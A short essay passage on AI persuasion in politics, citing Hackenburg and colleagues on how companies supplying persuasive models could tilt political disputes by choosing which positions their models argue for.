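If rival politicians all have equally persuasive AI, none of them gains much of an edge from it, and power might even become more evenly spread. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this wouldn't limit the companies that supply the AI, which could decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that let its model argue well for only one side of a dispute would give that side an edge of several points in every conversation. This would matter even if the model had no ambitions of its own.
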